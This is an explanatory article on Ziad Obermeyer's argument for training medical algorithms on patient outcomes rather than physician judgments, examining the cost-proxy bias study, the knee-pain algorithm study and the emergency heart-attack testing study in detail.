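# Ziad Obermeyer's case for training medical algorithms on patient outcomes, not physician judgments

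## The argument: what a medical algorithm should learn from

Ziad Obermeyer is an emergency physician and an associate professor at the University of California, Berkeley, where he builds machine-learning tools for medicine and studies how existing ones go wrong. He co-founded Nightingale Open Science, a nonprofit that gives researchers free access to medical images paired with records of what later happened to the patients, and Dandelion Health, a company that supplies hospital data to developers of medical algorithms. His central argument is that many medical algorithms learn to predict what a doctor concluded, when they should learn to predict what happened to the patient. Developers choose what an algorithm will learn to predict before they start training it. Obermeyer has a commercial stake in the matter because Dandelion's data link physiological recordings to patients' outcomes over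 time, according to *Lowering the Cost of Healthcare* (Obermeyer, 2025).

Obermeyer told MIT Sloan Management Review that the research grew out of his own emergency shifts, after which he would lie awake thinking about a patient he had sent home or a test he had not ordered. He came to see diagnosis as a prediction problem. A doctor reduces laboratory results, X-rays and the patient's appearance to a single variable, such as whether the patient has pneumonia. Algorithms are good at this if they have the right answers to learn from.

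### Training targets

Obermeyer's argument concerns supervised algorithms. A developer collects thousands of past cases, each with some inputs *x* (the pixels of an X-ray, laboratory values, age) and one recorded quantity *y* for the algorithm to predict, called the training target, or label. During training, the program repeatedly computes a prediction *f(x)* for every case, measures how far it falls from *y*, and adjusts its internal numbers to shrink the average gap. The developer then tests the result on cases held back from training.

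This procedure is the same whatever *y* means. If *y* is a radiologist's opinion, *f* predicts radiologists' opinions, and a perfect test score means that its predictions match those opinions in every test case.

A judgment target records what a clinician concluded or decided. *Diagnosing Physician Error with Machine Learning* (Obermeyer, 2023) gives the example of an algorithm that Gulshan and colleagues published in 2016 to detect diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina, from photographs of the eye. Its target was the grade that eye doctors had assigned. An outcome target records what happened to the patient or what the patient reports. *The reinvention of medicine with AI* (Obermeyer and Gossen) describes a model that predicts sudden cardiac death, as recorded on death certificates, from an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Often the quantity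 that matters isn't in the data, so developers use another quantity, called a proxy, in its place.

Modern image recognition developed on ordinary photographs, where human judgments work well as training targets. ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs with captions that people wrote, drove much of the progress, and if people agree that a photograph shows a cat, it does. But a radiologist who finds nothing wrong with a knee can be mistaken. Obermeyer told MIT Sloan Management Review that this gives medicine a more complicated relationship with the truth. He also said that academic incentives do little to help, because a computer scientist's chance of getting a paper into a conference hardly depends on how good the labels were.

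Training algorithms on physician judgments is defensible. In a clinic with no eye specialist, an algorithm that agrees with eye specialists is useful even if it repeats their mistakes. In *Where machine learning fits into health and economics*, slides for a 2025 talk, Obermeyer says automation brings lower cost and less noise. But he calls it an "unambitious goal" and says it replicates all the problems in human judgment.

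### The premises

Laid out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Doctors err systematically: their mistakes follow patterns and do not fall at random.
2. A model trained on doctors' judgments can at best match the doctors, and it inherits their errors.
3. Outcomes carry information that doctors did not use.
4. So a model trained on outcomes can exceed doctors and correct them.

The claim that a model can at best match the doctors it learns from is too strong, because a model can average out their random errors. If ten radiologists each make occasional mistakes, on different films and for unrelated reasons, a model fitted to all their readings may well be more reliable than any one of them. But averaging does not remove an error that all ten share. Some developers use the majority vote of five radiologists as the label, a practice Obermeyer was sceptical of in the same interview, and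 a vote cannot correct for an incomplete rule that all five learned. The argument therefore has to specify that doctors err systematically, and much of the evidence for it has to show that their errors have a pattern.

Whether outcomes carry unused information is an empirical question, and the answer could differ by disease. An X-ray might contain nothing about a patient's pain beyond what a radiologist already sees, and then training a model on pain would gain nothing. The conclusion is also only that a model *can* outperform doctors. Doctors have information that never reaches the data, such as what they learn from a physical examination. For this reason, Obermeyer warns in his 2025 slides against treating the algorithm as an "arbiter of truth". When it disagrees with a doctor, somebody still has to find out from the patient's health which of them was right.

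### An invented example

Suppose that groups A and B each have 1,000 patients, and that 200 patients in each group have the same disease. (The numbers are made up.) On a scan, the disease appears as either a bright spot or a faint shadow. Doctors were trained to look for the spot, and they ignore the shadow. For simplicity, assume they never diagnose the disease in a healthy patient. In group A, 160 of the sick patients have the spot and 40 have the shadow. In group B, 100 have the spot and 100 have the shadow. Doctors therefore detect 80% of cases in group A and 50% in group B, even though they bear no ill will toward anyone.

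| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who have the disease | 200 | 200 |
| Patients whom doctors diagnose | 160 | 100 |
| Patients flagged by a model trained on diagnoses | 160 | 100 |
| Patients flagged by a model trained on outcomes | 200 | 200 |

In the diagnosis data, every patient with a spot is labeled "sick" and every patient with a shadow is labeled "healthy". A model trained on those labels learns to classify patients the same way. Its output matches the doctors' diagnoses for all 2,000 patients, so a developer who tests it against those diagnoses will report 100% accuracy. But the model misses 140 of the 400 sick people, and 100 of those 140 are in group B.

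If the model is instead trained on whether the disease became apparent over the following years, it flags all 400, because the shadow is correlated with illness in these data. No one has to specify the shadow or the groups in advance.

The example favors the argument because its records include an outcome for every patient. Suppose instead that the outcome is a biopsy result, and that doctors order biopsies only for patients with a spot. Then no patient with a shadow has a result, so the model cannot learn that the shadow matters. Researchers use the term "selective labels" for this problem, in which outcomes are recorded only for patients whom doctors chose to test.

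### From better inputs to better targets

Obermeyer's early writing focused mostly on a model's inputs. In *Predicting the Future*, an essay in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Obermeyer and Emanuel (2016) imagined using a chest X-ray to predict death. A conventional statistical model would use the radiologist's reading of the film, a word such as "normal" or "effusion" (a build-up of fluid). They proposed giving the model the pixels instead, so that the radiologist's vocabulary would no longer limit what it could use.

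Death is an outcome target, so the essay already contained part of the later argument. But it also predicted that algorithms would displace much of the work of radiologists and pathologists, and it treated a verdict of malignant or benign as a clear standard to train on, unlike a diagnosis of sepsis. For those two specialties, it still took the doctor's judgment as the truth. The two men did see a problem with the records used as inputs. They noted that blood lactate might predict death well, but only a small and unrepresentative group of patients is ever tested for it.

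A year later, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017) extended the suspicion to the target, the variable an algorithm is trained to predict. In *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?*, they argued that health data measure both inputs and outcomes imperfectly, so algorithms can reproduce and even magnify human error. Sendhil Mullainathan is an economist who later founded Nightingale with Obermeyer. "Moral hazard" is the economists' term for the tendency to use more of something, here medical care, when someone else pays.

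They illustrated this with a model that predicts stroke in emergency patients from hospital records. Some of the strong predictors, such as an earlier stroke, made medical sense. Others, such as a past accidental injury, screening for colon cancer, and sinusitis, had no medical link to stroke. These are all signs that a person seeks care.

To see why that matters, consider how a stroke gets into the data. The event in the brain leaves no entry of its own. What the records contain is a code, and the code appears only if the patient goes to hospital, a doctor orders the right test, and somebody calls the result a stroke. Leaving false diagnoses aside,

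P(recorded stroke) = P(stroke) × P(patient seeks care, given a stroke) × P(doctor diagnoses it, given a stroke and a visit).

A variable can predict the left-hand side through any of the three factors on the right. Suppose two people, one insured and one uninsured, each have a 1% chance of a stroke (the figures are again invented). If they had one, the insured person would go to hospital 90% of the time and the uninsured person 50%. A doctor who saw either of them would recognise the stroke 90% of the time. Their chances of a *recorded* stroke are therefore 0.81% and 0.45%. A model that predicts the record with perfect accuracy will rate the insured person's risk almost twice as high, though both are equally likely to have a stroke.

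Obermeyer's main qualification to his own argument is that a recorded number is not necessarily an outcome. A stroke code looks like an outcome, but it partly reflects physicians' judgments and the patient's own decisions. By September 2017 he was warning that algorithms trained on such records would also learn overtesting, overdiagnosis and the neglect of people who cannot pay, and that noticing this takes someone who knows how clinical decisions produce the data.

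### Cost in place of need

In 2019 Obermeyer, Mullainathan and two colleagues reported in *Science* that a widely used product had this kind of fault. MedCity News' *When algorithms help — and when they hurt* (2021) attributes the algorithm to the company Optum. Health systems used it to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people at high risk of getting sicker. In 2023 Obermeyer described one health system's routine to the Commonwealth Fund. The algorithm scored every patient three times a year. Those in the top few percent entered the programme automatically, doctors considered roughly the next half, and the bottom half were excluded without review.

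The developers wanted to predict who would get sick, but no data set has a single variable for that. Evidence of sickness is spread across blood pressure readings, kidney tests, prescriptions and hospital stays, so they predicted one convenient number, the patient's future health-care cost. Cost is a reasonable proxy because sick people do cost more. But Black patients face more barriers to care, and the health system spends less on them than on white patients with the same conditions. Obermeyer (2024), in *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, stressed that the algorithm was right about its target when it predicted that Black patients would cost less. As a result, it ranked them too low for help.

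At a given score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients. If the disparity had been corrected, 46.5% of the patients who got extra help would have been Black, instead of 17.7%.

The finding comes from one algorithm at one academic medical center. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* points out that the team cautioned it might not apply to other implementations. Obermeyer told the Commonwealth Fund that follow-up work found many other health systems using the algorithm in much the same way, and that the company estimates it screens 70 million people a year. This is evidence of how widely the bias might reach, but weaker evidence of how large it is elsewhere.

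The study is indirect evidence for the argument about doctors. It shows that the choice of target can determine who gets help, even when the model predicts its target well, but it does not test whether an algorithm performs better than a physician.

### Listening to the patient

Obermeyer bases the constructive half of his case on a study of knee X-rays, which he has used in talks and interviews since 2021. In his slides for the National Academies, he describes the typical approach, training an algorithm to match human performance, as "exactly what we don't want to do". He then presents two possible targets for the same X-ray: "Learn from the radiologist" and "Listen to the patient". He told MIT Sloan Management Review that a model that encodes the radiologist's knowledge also encodes the radiologist's errors and biases, so his team trained theirs to predict what the patient said about the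 knee. The model accounted for patients' pain better than radiologists' grades did, and the gain was largest for Black patients.

By 2023, Obermeyer described the aim more ambitiously, as getting AI "to learn from nature, not humans". In the same slides, which are about heart attacks, he suggested picking a target by asking which variable the algorithm is actually predicting, and then what data one would collect with unlimited money. His own answer was a blockage seen in the arteries of the heart during an invasive test, which he called a good but imperfect proxy. In 2026, Obermeyer and Gossen similarly conceded that death certificates can include sudden deaths not caused by an abnormal heart rhythm.

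Calling these targets "nature" is therefore not quite accurate, because people have to order the artery tests and fill in the death certificates. Of the targets in his three studies, only the pain score comes directly from the patient.

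## Knee pain: an algorithm trained on what patients report

Knee osteoarthritis is a gradual breakdown of the joint. Black patients and people with low incomes or less education report more pain from it than other patients whose X-rays look equally bad to a radiologist. Researchers had mostly attributed the extra pain to causes outside the knee. Mullainathan lists the usual explanations in *Human and Machine Intelligence in Medicine*: life stress, less access to pain medication, different ways of coping and less social support. Where doctors locate the cause affects treatment. As Obermeyer told Science Friday's *Can An Algorithm Explain Your Knee Pain?* (2021), a doctor who finds a problem on the X-ray may send the patient to a surgeon or a physical therapist, while a doctor who sees a normal X-ray starts looking elsewhere for the cause.

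This reasoning assumes that the radiologist's grade captures everything wrong with the knee. The computer scientist Emma Pierson tested that assumption with David Cutler, Jure Leskovec, Mullainathan and Obermeyer. Their study, which Obermeyer cites in his talks, appeared in *Nature Medicine* in January 2021. They checked how much of the gap between groups their neural network's pain predictions could account for.

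### The grade and the questionnaire

The Kellgren–Lawrence grade (KLG), which dates from 1957, runs from 0 to 4. Radiologists assign it mainly by looking for bony spurs and narrowing of the space between the bones, and a grade of 2 or more counts as osteoarthritis. Obermeyer, in *Algorithms Can Fight Bias*, traces it to studies of coal miners in Lancashire, England, which did not mention the miners' race or sex. If some kind of damage causes pain but was rare among those miners, the scale may omit it, and radiologists who learned the scale would then systematically overlook it. This is a hypothesis, and the study did not identify any such damage.

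The paper measured pain with the Knee injury and Osteoarthritis Outcome Score (KOOS), a questionnaire about how often the knee hurts and how badly it hurts during activities such as straightening it fully. A score of 100 means no pain, and lower scores mean more pain. Black patients' average score was 10.6 points lower, although the paper describes their pain scores as "higher" because they had more pain. The difference is large compared with the standard deviation of 16.2 points across all patients. The paper counts any score of 86.1 or below as severe pain, which is a standard cut-off but includes milder pain than the word "severe" suggests. Black patients were in severe pain 58% of the time, compared with 38% for patients overall.

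### How the team trained the network

The data came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a study funded by the National Institutes of Health that followed people aged 45 to 79 who had knee osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. Pierson's team used data from 4,172 of them. Each knee at each visit counted as one observation, for a total of 36,369. Before any analysis, the team set aside 1,295 patients, 16% of them Black, and did not use their data until the model was final. All the results below come from those patients.

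The network's only input was an X-ray of both knees. Its output, called ALG-P, is the KOOS score it predicts for one knee. *A Better Measuring Stick* (2021), an article by Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), wrongly states that the network also evaluated race, income and body mass index.

Pain was the main training target but not the only one. The network also had to predict 19 features that radiologists had recorded from the same films, including the KLG. Training minimised

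(pain − predicted pain)² + λ × Σ (feature − predicted feature)²,

where the sum runs over the 19 features and λ sets how much they count. The team added the second term to steer the network toward medically meaningful parts of the image, and chose the final version by its accuracy on pain alone. So the choice in Obermeyer's slides between learning from the radiologist and listening to the patient is cleaner than what the study did. The algorithm learned from both, with the patient's report in charge.

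### How much of the gap the X-ray accounts for

To measure the gap, the team fitted a regression:

pain = *a* + *b* × (patient is Black) + *c* × severity.

The coefficient *b* is the difference in pain between Black and non-Black patients whose knee disease is equally severe according to the measure in the last term. To compare the two measures fairly, the team first put both on the KOOS scale by converting each KLG into the pain score that usually went with it in the training data.

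With no severity term, *b* is 10.6 points. Adding KLG lowers it to 9.7, so the radiologist's grade accounts for (10.6 − 9.7) / 10.6, or about 9%, of the gap. Adding ALG-P instead lowers it to 6.1, so ALG-P accounts for (10.6 − 6.1) / 10.6, or about 43%, of the gap (95% confidence interval 33% to 56%). The same calculation works for income and education.

| Gap in pain, in KOOS points | Unadjusted | Adjusted for KLG | Adjusted for ALG-P |
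|---|---|---|---|
| Black and non-Black patients | 10.6 | 9.7 (9% less) | 6.1 (43% less) |
| Income below and above $50,000 | 4.2 | 3.5 (16% less) | 2.9 (32% less) |
| Without and with a college degree | 5.3 | 4.9 (8% less) | 3.7 (30% less) |

More than half of the racial gap remains after the adjustment, so Leskovec went well beyond the result when he told Stanford HAI that "the pain is, in fact, in the knee, not somewhere else". Bapu Jena, a physician and health-policy researcher, seems closer to the evidence. He suggested in Tradeoffs that stress and other outside factors may still matter a good deal but may have received too much of the attention.

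*Elucidating factors contributing to disparities in pain-related experiences among adults* (Mickle, Domenico and colleagues, 2023) provides independent evidence for the outside factors. Among 468 Black and white adults with knee pain, income, employment, education, neighbourhood disadvantage, discrimination, stress and similar variables together explained 22.3% of the variation in pain intensity. Once the model also included age, weight and other health measures, sociodemographic group added only 5 percentage points. However, the researchers entered the social variables first, so any variation these shared with group membership was attributed to them, and the model contained no X-ray measure. The two accounts are also compatible, because years of heavy work can wear out a joint, and then both a low income and the X-ray will predict pain.

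The team also retrained the network without any Black patients. This version reduced the racial gap 2.3 times as much as KLG did, while networks trained on equally large samples that included Black patients reduced it 4.9 times as much on average. The team concluded that much of the algorithm's advantage came from the diversity of its training data.

The other experiment simulated a rule for knee replacement. A knee qualified if the patient had severe pain and a KLG of 3 or 4. The team then replaced KLG with ALG-P, divided into five bins the same sizes as the KLG grades so that the number of knees counted as severely diseased stayed the same. The share of knees that qualified rose from 11% to 22% for Black patients, from 10% to 13% for lower-income patients, and from 9% to 14% for patients without a degree. African American patients are about 40% less likely than others to get a knee replacement,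 according to Said Ibrahim, a health-inequality researcher at Weill Cornell Medicine who was not involved in the study (Health Policy Institute of Ohio, *Using patient feedback in healthcare artificial intelligence could reduce health disparities*, 2021). Formal guidelines don't set a KLG threshold for surgery, and the team called this part of its work speculative. The data don't show that the newly eligible patients would feel better after an operation.

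### Whether the network recognises race

Obermeyer's central inference, as stated in his slides, is that if pain is predictable from an image of the knee, the pain is in the knee. That holds only if the image contains no other information about the patient that correlates with pain, and medical images contain a lot of such information. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* tested whether networks could identify race from images of the chest, neck, breast and hand, though apparently not the knee. Such models can do so even where clinicians see no distinguishing feature, according to Stanford HAI's *Hidden Racial Variables?*. Obermeyer accepts the general point, having co-written *Implications of predicting race variables from medical images* (Zou, Gichoya and colleagues, 2023), which says that AI models can infer many patient features from images in ways that humans cannot.

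A network that could recognise race would gain accuracy by predicting more pain for every Black patient, because Black patients report more. Adjusting for its predictions would then shrink the racial gap in pain without revealing anything about knees.

The team had two replies. ALG-P still predicted pain after they controlled for race, income and education: one point of ALG-P went with 0.83 points of reported pain, compared with 0.94 before. And it predicted pain better than KLG did within each group, Black and non-Black patients included. Both results show that the network found something other than race. They don't show that this something is what closed the gap. In a regression like the one above,

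remaining gap = 10.6 − slope × (difference between the groups' average ALG-P),

where the slope is the number of points of pain that go with one point of ALG-P among patients of the same race. Suppose the slope is 0.9 and the network, having recognised race, predicts an extra 3 points of pain for every Black patient. (These figures are invented.) The gap shrinks by 2.7 points. The slope doesn't change, and neither does the accuracy within each group, so both of the team's tests would come out exactly as before.

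The retraining experiment is better evidence on this point, although the team ran it for another purpose. A network trained without Black patients cannot learn that Black patients report more pain, yet it still explained 2.3 times as much of the gap as KLG did, which would be roughly a fifth. It is hard to attribute that part to race recognition. The rest of the 43% could come from kinds of damage that are more common in Black patients, as the team believes, or from race itself. The paper does not report how well a network can identify race from these X-rays, which would help separate the two explanations.

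### Artefacts in the images

Race is one example of a wider problem called shortcut learning, which *RoentMod* defines as a model relying on spurious correlations in its training data. Mullainathan himself warns about it, citing a chest X-ray model that seemed to detect disease but had learned to detect the pen marks radiologists had left on the films.

In 2024 Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling showed how easily this happens with the same dataset that Pierson's team had used. They trained networks on its knee X-rays to predict whether patients abstained from beer or from refried beans. The networks did surprisingly well, as Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* recounts, although nobody thinks a knee X-ray shows whether someone eats beans. They relied on clues such as differences in X-ray equipment and markers of the clinical site, and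 when the researchers removed one clue, the networks used others. Hill concluded that "the burden of proof just goes way up" when researchers use such models to discover new patterns in medicine.

Pierson's team had anticipated some of this. They controlled for recruitment site, visit, age, sex, body mass index, smoking, drinking and several other variables, which reduced the slope on ALG-P from 0.94 to 0.77. They also made heatmaps by covering one patch of the image at a time and measuring how much the prediction changed. In the example they published, the influential regions were in and around the joint. This is weak reassurance, because a prediction can depend on the wrong feature within the correct region, as *Mask of Truth* found with photographs of the eye.

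The researchers' best check was to train on four of the five recruitment sites and test on the fifth, repeating this for each site. The network couldn't use quirks of one clinic's equipment to make predictions at a clinic it hadn't seen. Averaged over the five tests, ALG-P accounted for 31% of the racial gap and KLG for 7%. ALG-P therefore still accounted for more of the gap than radiologists' grades did, but 31% is probably a better guide than 43% to how it would perform in a new hospital. The test doesn't rule out that the network relied on recognising patients' race, which it could do at any site.

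### Low accuracy and unknown features

ALG-P explains 16% of the variation in pain between observations (R² = 0.16), against 10% for KLG. The team answered that they wanted to explain a difference between groups, which doesn't require explaining most of the variation between individuals. Race explains only about 6% of the variation in pain (0.16 × 0.84 × 10.6² / 16.2²), given that 16% of patients are Black, the racial gap is 10.6 points and the standard deviation is 16.2. So a measure can account for much of the racial gap while predicting individuals' pain badly.

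The low R² matters much more for a surgeon with one patient. Guessing the average for everyone gives a typical error of 16.2 points. An R² of 0.16 reduces that to about 14.8, but KLG already reduces it to about 15.4.

It is also unclear what the network detects. The 19 features that radiologists had recorded explain 73% of the variation in ALG-P, but controlling for them left its relationship with pain unchanged, so the network was doing more than reweighting familiar signs. Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), which shows cartilage and bone marrow, ought to help here. For the 22% of observations with a graded MRI scan, radiologists' readings of the scan accounted for 2% of the racial gap and ALG-P for 52%. The team took this as further evidence that standard measures miss something. It could equally raise suspicion, because if the hidden cause were damage to cartilage, meniscus or marrow, one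 would expect the MRI readings to pick up more of it. (The team had condensed those readings into ten yes-or-no variables, which may have lost detail.)

Obermeyer told Science Friday that the algorithm can only point to a part of the X-ray and "tell you, look there". He proposed finding pairs of knees that radiologists grade alike but the algorithm scores differently, then comparing their MRI scans and asking doctors what differs.

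In *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning*, the philosophers Grote and Keeling (2022) call the missing explanation a serious obstacle to using the algorithm. They argue that if the extra pain comes from stress or physically demanding work, additional operations will do more harm than good, because the pain is likely to return.

### Reported pain as the standard of truth

Grote and Keeling note that the study treats the KOOS score as its "ground truth". Two people who feel the same pain may fill in the questionnaire differently, but the patient's report is still the best evidence of how much a knee hurts. A radiologist's grade can look more objective, but it is a poor substitute because it measures something else and explains only 10% of the pain patients report.

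Patients' pain reports are more than noise or attitude. Among patients who started with the same pain, a one-standard-deviation worsening in ALG-P was associated with 1.5 times the odds of severe pain at later visits. It also predicted a slight worsening in the KLG, which radiologists assign, even though ALG-P was learned largely from subjective reports. Reported pain is a weaker guide to surgery, because the outcome that matters there is whether a new joint relieves the pain, and the network did not learn from that.

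Grote and Keeling mainly use the study to ask whether it is fair to use an algorithm that is more accurate for Black patients than for white patients. They call such a tool an "affirmative algorithm" and argue that doctors may use it so long as the joint decisions of doctor and algorithm are fair. In their example, the doctor is right for 70% of Black and 90% of white patients, and the algorithm is right for 90% of Black and 70% of white patients. If the final decision follows whichever judgment has the higher confidence, and that confidence is well founded, both groups could get 90% accuracy. They admit that the premise is speculative. It also fits the knee study poorly, since ALG-P predicted pain better than KLG among non-Black patients too. Their demand for field trials, possibly randomised, does not depend on the premise.

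### Later evidence

As of late 2026, no one appears to have published a replication of the result in other patients or run a trial of ALG-P in care. *Promises and limitations of deep learning for predicting knee osteoarthritis progression*, a 2026 review of 33 studies, found a similar weakness in the wider field: 97% of the studies had trained their models on data from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, and only 27% had tested them on outside data.

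Suitable data are now available in the *Emory Knee Radiograph (MRKR) Dataset* (2024), which Obermeyer's nonprofit Nightingale hosts. It contains pain scores and 503,261 X-rays from 83,011 patients, 40.4% of them African American. Alkhatatbeh, Alkhatatbeh and colleagues (2026), in *Racial disparities in pain and total knee arthroplasty across knee osteoarthritis phenotypes*, used the dataset to sort 20,030 patients into three clusters by X-ray grade (Kellgren-Lawrence), pain, age and other illnesses. In one cluster, pain averaged 8 out of 10 although the X-rays showed only moderate disease. Of the patients in that cluster, 54% were Black, compared with 29% in the cluster with the worst X-rays. A one-standard-deviation rise in X-ray grade doubled the rate of knee replacement, while the same rise in pain barely changed it. However, the model also adjusted for cluster, which would have absorbed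 some of the effect of pain.

These results confirm the original puzzle in a new population and fit the claim that surgery depends more on the X-ray grade than on pain, but they don't test ALG-P. Alkhatatbeh and colleagues also draw nearly the opposite lesson for treatment. They suggest that identifying the high-pain group could lead doctors to refer these patients for pain that arises in the nervous system instead of repeatedly treating the joint. Running the 2021 algorithm, whose code is public, on those patients' X-rays could start to settle the disagreement.

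## Heart attack: an algorithm trained on test results

Every patient in the knee study had filled in a pain questionnaire, so the network always had an outcome to learn from. Heart attacks are harder to study this way because only a small minority of emergency patients get the test that would reveal one. In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019) used an algorithm to look for patients doctors had tested needlessly and patients they had wrongly left untested. The *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published the study in 2022. The figures in the latest working-paper version, from April 2023, differ somewhat from those in earlier versions.

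### The decision to test

A heart attack here means a new blockage in the arteries that supply the heart. Doctors can reopen the artery with a small metal tube called a stent or bypass it surgically, but they have to act quickly. A blockage may cause only nausea or shortness of breath, which acid reflux and viral infections can also cause. An ECG and a blood test for troponin, a substance that dying heart muscle releases, are cheap and helpful, but neither can confirm a blockage. Confirming one requires catheterization, in which a cardiologist passes an instrument into the arteries, injects dye and takes X-rays. It costs tens of thousands of dollars and can cause kidney failure or a stroke. Some patients first have a stress test, which monitors the heart during exercise and costs thousands of dollars. The study counts patients as tested if they had catheterization or a stress test within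 ten days.

The data cover 246,265 visits by 129,859 patients to one top-ranked urban hospital between 2010 and 2015. They exclude people aged 80 or over and those already seriously ill. Doctors tested patients in 2.9% of visits, and 14.6% of those tests led to a stent or bypass surgery.

The model combined decision trees with a linear regression. Its inputs were 16,405 variables covering the patient's diagnoses, procedures, laboratory results and vital signs from the previous two years, plus the symptom the triage nurse recorded on arrival. It used nothing that staff learned later in the visit. The researchers trained it on three quarters of the patients and evaluated it on the rest.

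A model trained to predict whom doctors test would have reproduced any habit of over-testing, so the team trained theirs to predict the test's result. They had to infer that result from treatment. If a stent or bypass followed, they counted the test as positive, because they assumed a cardiologist who finds a blockage will treat it. The target therefore still depends on a doctor's decision. If cardiologists treat too readily, tests will look more useful than they are, and the team would underestimate over-testing.

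### Tests that found little

The researchers sorted the tested patients in the evaluation group into fifths by predicted risk. They estimated the cost of testing per year of life gained in each fifth, assuming, based on clinical trials, that treatment removes a quarter of the harm a blockage causes.

| Predicted risk | Tests leading to treatment | Cost per life-year | Share of visits with a test |
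|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 1.1% | $1,352,466 | 1.2% |
| Second | 3.6% | $318,603 | 1.7% |
| Third | 7.0% | $192,482 | 4.7% |
| Fourth | 16.8% | $114,146 | 8.8% |
| Highest fifth | 42.9% | $46,017 | 38.3% |

Testing cost $89,714 per life-year on average, which looks worthwhile, but many of the tests had very little value. At a common limit of $150,000 per life-year, the hospital could have dropped 62.4% of its tests.

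This is the more secure of the two main findings. Doctors may know things that aren't in the model's data, but they had already used that knowledge when they chose these patients for testing, and the tests still found almost nothing. But the calculation assumes that a test helps only by leading to treatment, so it doesn't count the reassurance of a negative result.

### Selective labels

The last column of the table suggests the opposite error. Doctors left 61.7% of the visits in the highest-risk group untested. It is much harder to establish whether that was a mistake, because nobody knows what tests would have found.

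Suppose that 100 patients have identical records: all are 60 years old, have diabetes and report chest pain. (The numbers are invented.) Doctors test 40 of them and find 20 blockages. A model trained on these results learns that such patients have a 50% risk, which implies 30 missed blockages among the 60 untested. If the doctors picked the 40 haphazardly, that is about right. But suppose the other 60 each had a bruise on the chest that explained the pain, an example that Baicker and Obermeyer, in *Overuse and Underuse of Health Care*, use, and only 3 of them have a blockage. The model never sees the bruise, so it still predicts 30. The data are identical in both cases: 20 positive results, 20 negative results and 60 blanks. More records of the same kind would not help, because the model learns

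P(blockage | record, tested),

and the accusation against doctors depends on

P(blockage | record, untested).

Mullainathan and Obermeyer show that the problem is large in their data. Tests in the evaluation group found 266 blockages. Taken at face value, the model's predictions implied another 2,738 among high-risk patients whom doctors had not tested, a number Mullainathan and Obermeyer call implausible. They also built a version of the model that used ECG recordings, which the main model lacked because many patients never had one. Adding the ECG lowered the predicted risk for 97.5% of the patients who had one and for all of the highest-risk untested patients, so doctors had been using real information that the main model did not have.

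For this reason, the study uses the algorithm only to pick out groups of patients, and evaluates the doctors by what happened to each group. A poor algorithm might fail to find a group that doctors treat incorrectly, but it can't change whether untested patients later have heart attacks.

### What happened to the untested patients

If doctors were right to leave the high-risk patients untested, few of those patients should have come to harm soon afterwards. The researchers counted three kinds of adverse event within 30 days: a heart problem diagnosed late and confirmed by a troponin test, a dangerous heart rhythm, and death. They left out patients whose doctors had evidently noticed heart damage during the visit. They used a benchmark of 2%, the risk above which widely used clinical rules recommend considering a test.

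Among all eligible untested patients, 1.1% had an adverse event. The rate was 15.6% in the highest-risk tenth (using cut-offs from the tested patients) and 6.8% in the next tenth. The 15.6% figure is rough because the top group contains only 0.15% of untested patients, with roughly 90 visits and 14 events. The two groups together had a rate of 8.3%, from about 500 visits.

Leaving a high-risk patient untested isn't necessarily a mistake, since a doctor may recognise the danger and still decide that the patient is too frail for an invasive procedure. The researchers therefore looked for patients whom doctors had not suspected of having a heart problem at all. A doctor with even a slight suspicion will order an ECG, because it costs little and guides care even for patients who can't have a stent. Yet in the highest-risk quarter, 19.1% of patients had neither an ECG nor one of the definitive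 tests, and 4.3% of these had an adverse event. Among untested patients without a troponin test, 6.6% had an adverse event.

This answer assumes that doctors did not suspect a heart attack in patients who got no ECG, and that the events came from blockages a test would have found. The second assumption is weaker, because nearly half of the events in the highest-risk quarter were deaths, and the study counted deaths from any cause. The model's inputs also included a prediction of these same adverse events, learned from other untested patients, so its high-risk group was partly made up of patients likely to die or fall ill for any reason. The 2% benchmark also matters, because the researchers estimate that patients for whom a test would just meet the $150,000 limit have an event rate of at least 3.4% when untested, and 4.3% is not far above that.

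### Shifts that test more and shifts that test less

The other answer compares similar patients who arrive during different shifts, so it doesn't require guessing what doctors suspected. Patients can't choose which triage team is on duty when they arrive, and some teams' patients get tested more often than others'. If testing helps, patients who arrive during high-testing shifts should do better.

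The researchers compared 3,951 shifts, using each patient's first visit. For every patient they calculated the testing rate among *other* patients on the same shift, then estimated

death within a year = *a* + *b* × shift rate + *c* × risk + *d* × (risk × shift rate) + controls for the time and date.

Without the term in *d*, the shift rate had no detectable effect on deaths. An analyst who stopped there would conclude that the extra tests were wasted. With it, *d* was −0.43 (standard error 0.20), meaning that more testing went with fewer deaths as predicted risk rose. For patients in the highest-risk fifth, one-year mortality was 2.5 percentage points lower on the highest-testing shifts than on the lowest, a reduction of 32%. (Elsewhere the paper gives 2.6 points and 34%.)

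This comparison measures the effect of testing only if patients on high-testing and low-testing shifts are alike and the triage team affects survival only through testing. The first condition looks reasonable, since age, sex, race, income and heart-disease risk factors did not differ detectably between shifts, and the difference in predicted risk was tiny. The second is more doubtful, because a nurse who notices that a patient is sweating may also speed up other care. The researchers reply that better care in general should have helped everyone, but only the high-risk patients benefited. However, alert staff would probably help the sickest patients most.

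The size of the effect is also hard to believe. By one of the paper's estimates, doctors tested 5.8% of the highest-risk patients on low-testing shifts and 32.3% on high-testing shifts. If those 26.5 extra tests per 100 patients prevented 2.5 deaths, about one extra test in eleven saved a life within the year. Roughly 43% of tests in this group find a blockage, so treatment would have to save more than a fifth of the people who have one. If treatment removes only a quarter of the harm, as the cost calculations assume, nearly nine in ten of these people would otherwise have died within a year. Another comparison in the paper gives closer testing rates, 16.8% and 19.9%, which implies an even larger benefit per test. The true effect on mortality is probably smaller than the estimated 32%, which is only about twice its standard error and therefore quite uncertain.

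Baicker and Obermeyer point out that the data can't show what would happen if doctors tested at higher rates than in any of the shifts observed. The result therefore doesn't mean that doctors should test every high-risk patient.

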